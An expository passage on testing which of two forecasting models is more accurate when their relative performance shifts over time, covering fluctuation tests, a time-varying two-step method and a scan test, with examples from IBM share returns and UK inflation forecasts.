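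The start date of a comparison can decide its result. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, compared two models of the daily variance of IBM's share returns that differed only in whether they assumed normal or fatter-tailed errors. They applied the Diebold–Mariano test of equal accuracy with many starting dates. The test favoured one model for some dates, the other model for others, and neither for many.

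### Tests for changing relative performance

The fluctuation test (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) computes the average loss gap in every rolling window of a fixed length and standardises it by the long-run variance of the gap over the whole record. The largest value is significant only if it exceeds a threshold that accounts for searching many windows. The null hypothesis is that the forecasters are equally accurate at every date.

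Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that anything changed, because a constant gap also violates it. In the example with a break after 80 of 100 days, the standardised average over a 20-day window is about −2.2 before the break and +1.1 after it. A rejection would therefore most likely come from the owner's early lead, and the test could reject just as easily if that lead had lasted all 100 days.

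The first of the two steps in Richter and Smetanina's method estimates how the mean and variance of the loss gap have changed over time. They model each gap as depending on the previous one, with coefficients that change smoothly, and estimate the coefficients for each date by a regression that gives nearby dates more weight. At the end of the record only earlier dates are available, so the regression weights the data by age.

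The second step uses these estimates to answer two questions. One is which model did better overall. To answer it, they divide the estimated mean gap at each date by its standard deviation, average the results over nearly the whole record, and test the average with a bootstrap. Dividing by the standard deviation gives less influence to noisy periods, such as the early ones, when the models have little training data. It also means the test no longer compares the models' plain average losses. In one of their simulations, neither model was ahead on a plain average, but one did better in calm periods, and the test rejected equality 86% of the time at the 5% level.

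To predict which model will do better next, the method estimates the probability that the next gap in loss will be negative, with an interval around it. It clearly favors one model only if the interval excludes 0.5. For IBM, the overall test found no significant difference between the models (p = 0.86). But the probability that the fat-tailed model would have the lower loss on the next day was 0.31, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.37, so the method picked the other model.

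The two answers also differed for one-month-ahead forecasts of four US economic series. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had one of the two best historical records for industrial production and personal income. For the month after the sample ended, they ranked last for industrial production and both price indices. That ranking covers a single month, and the probability of winning ignores how much a forecaster wins or loses by. A forecaster who wins by 1 on 70% of days and loses by 5 on the rest has a higher average loss than its rival.

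Chen and colleagues designed their scan test for short spells of outperformance. Its one-sided null hypothesis is that a candidate forecast is no better than a benchmark in any month or at any horizon. For every stretch of 6 to 12 months and every horizon from 1 to 24 months, the test adds up the candidate's monthly advantages in absolute error and divides the sum by a number that grows with the length of the stretch and, slightly, with the spread of those advantages. The largest of these ratios is the test statistic. The spread has little influence because six monthly advantages can be nearly equal by chance, and dividing by a tiny spread would make a trivial lead look large.

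The search covered 34,776 combinations of stretch and horizon in 215 months of UK inflation forecasts, so some large ratios were bound to occur by luck. To see how large a ratio luck could produce, the researchers multiplied the gaps' deviations from their averages by random numbers centred on zero, found the largest ratio again, and repeated this 4,999 times. The random numbers are autocorrelated when the losses are. In the researchers' simulations, existing tests rejected far too often on short stretches, while the scan test kept close to its nominal error rate.

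The researchers used the test to decide which forecasts to combine. A candidate had to beat each forecast already in the pool, either over some short stretch or over the whole record, with each test at the 5% level. Because either result was enough, the chance of a false win in one comparison can approach 10%. The forecast from macroeconomic data beat the univariate one by this standard, and the forecast from shop prices beat both, despite its poor record before 2020.

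A forecaster's period of outperformance may be over by the time a test detects it. The scan test is therefore better for deciding whether to admit a forecaster to the pool than for setting its combination weight, which should still depend on the age-weighted losses.
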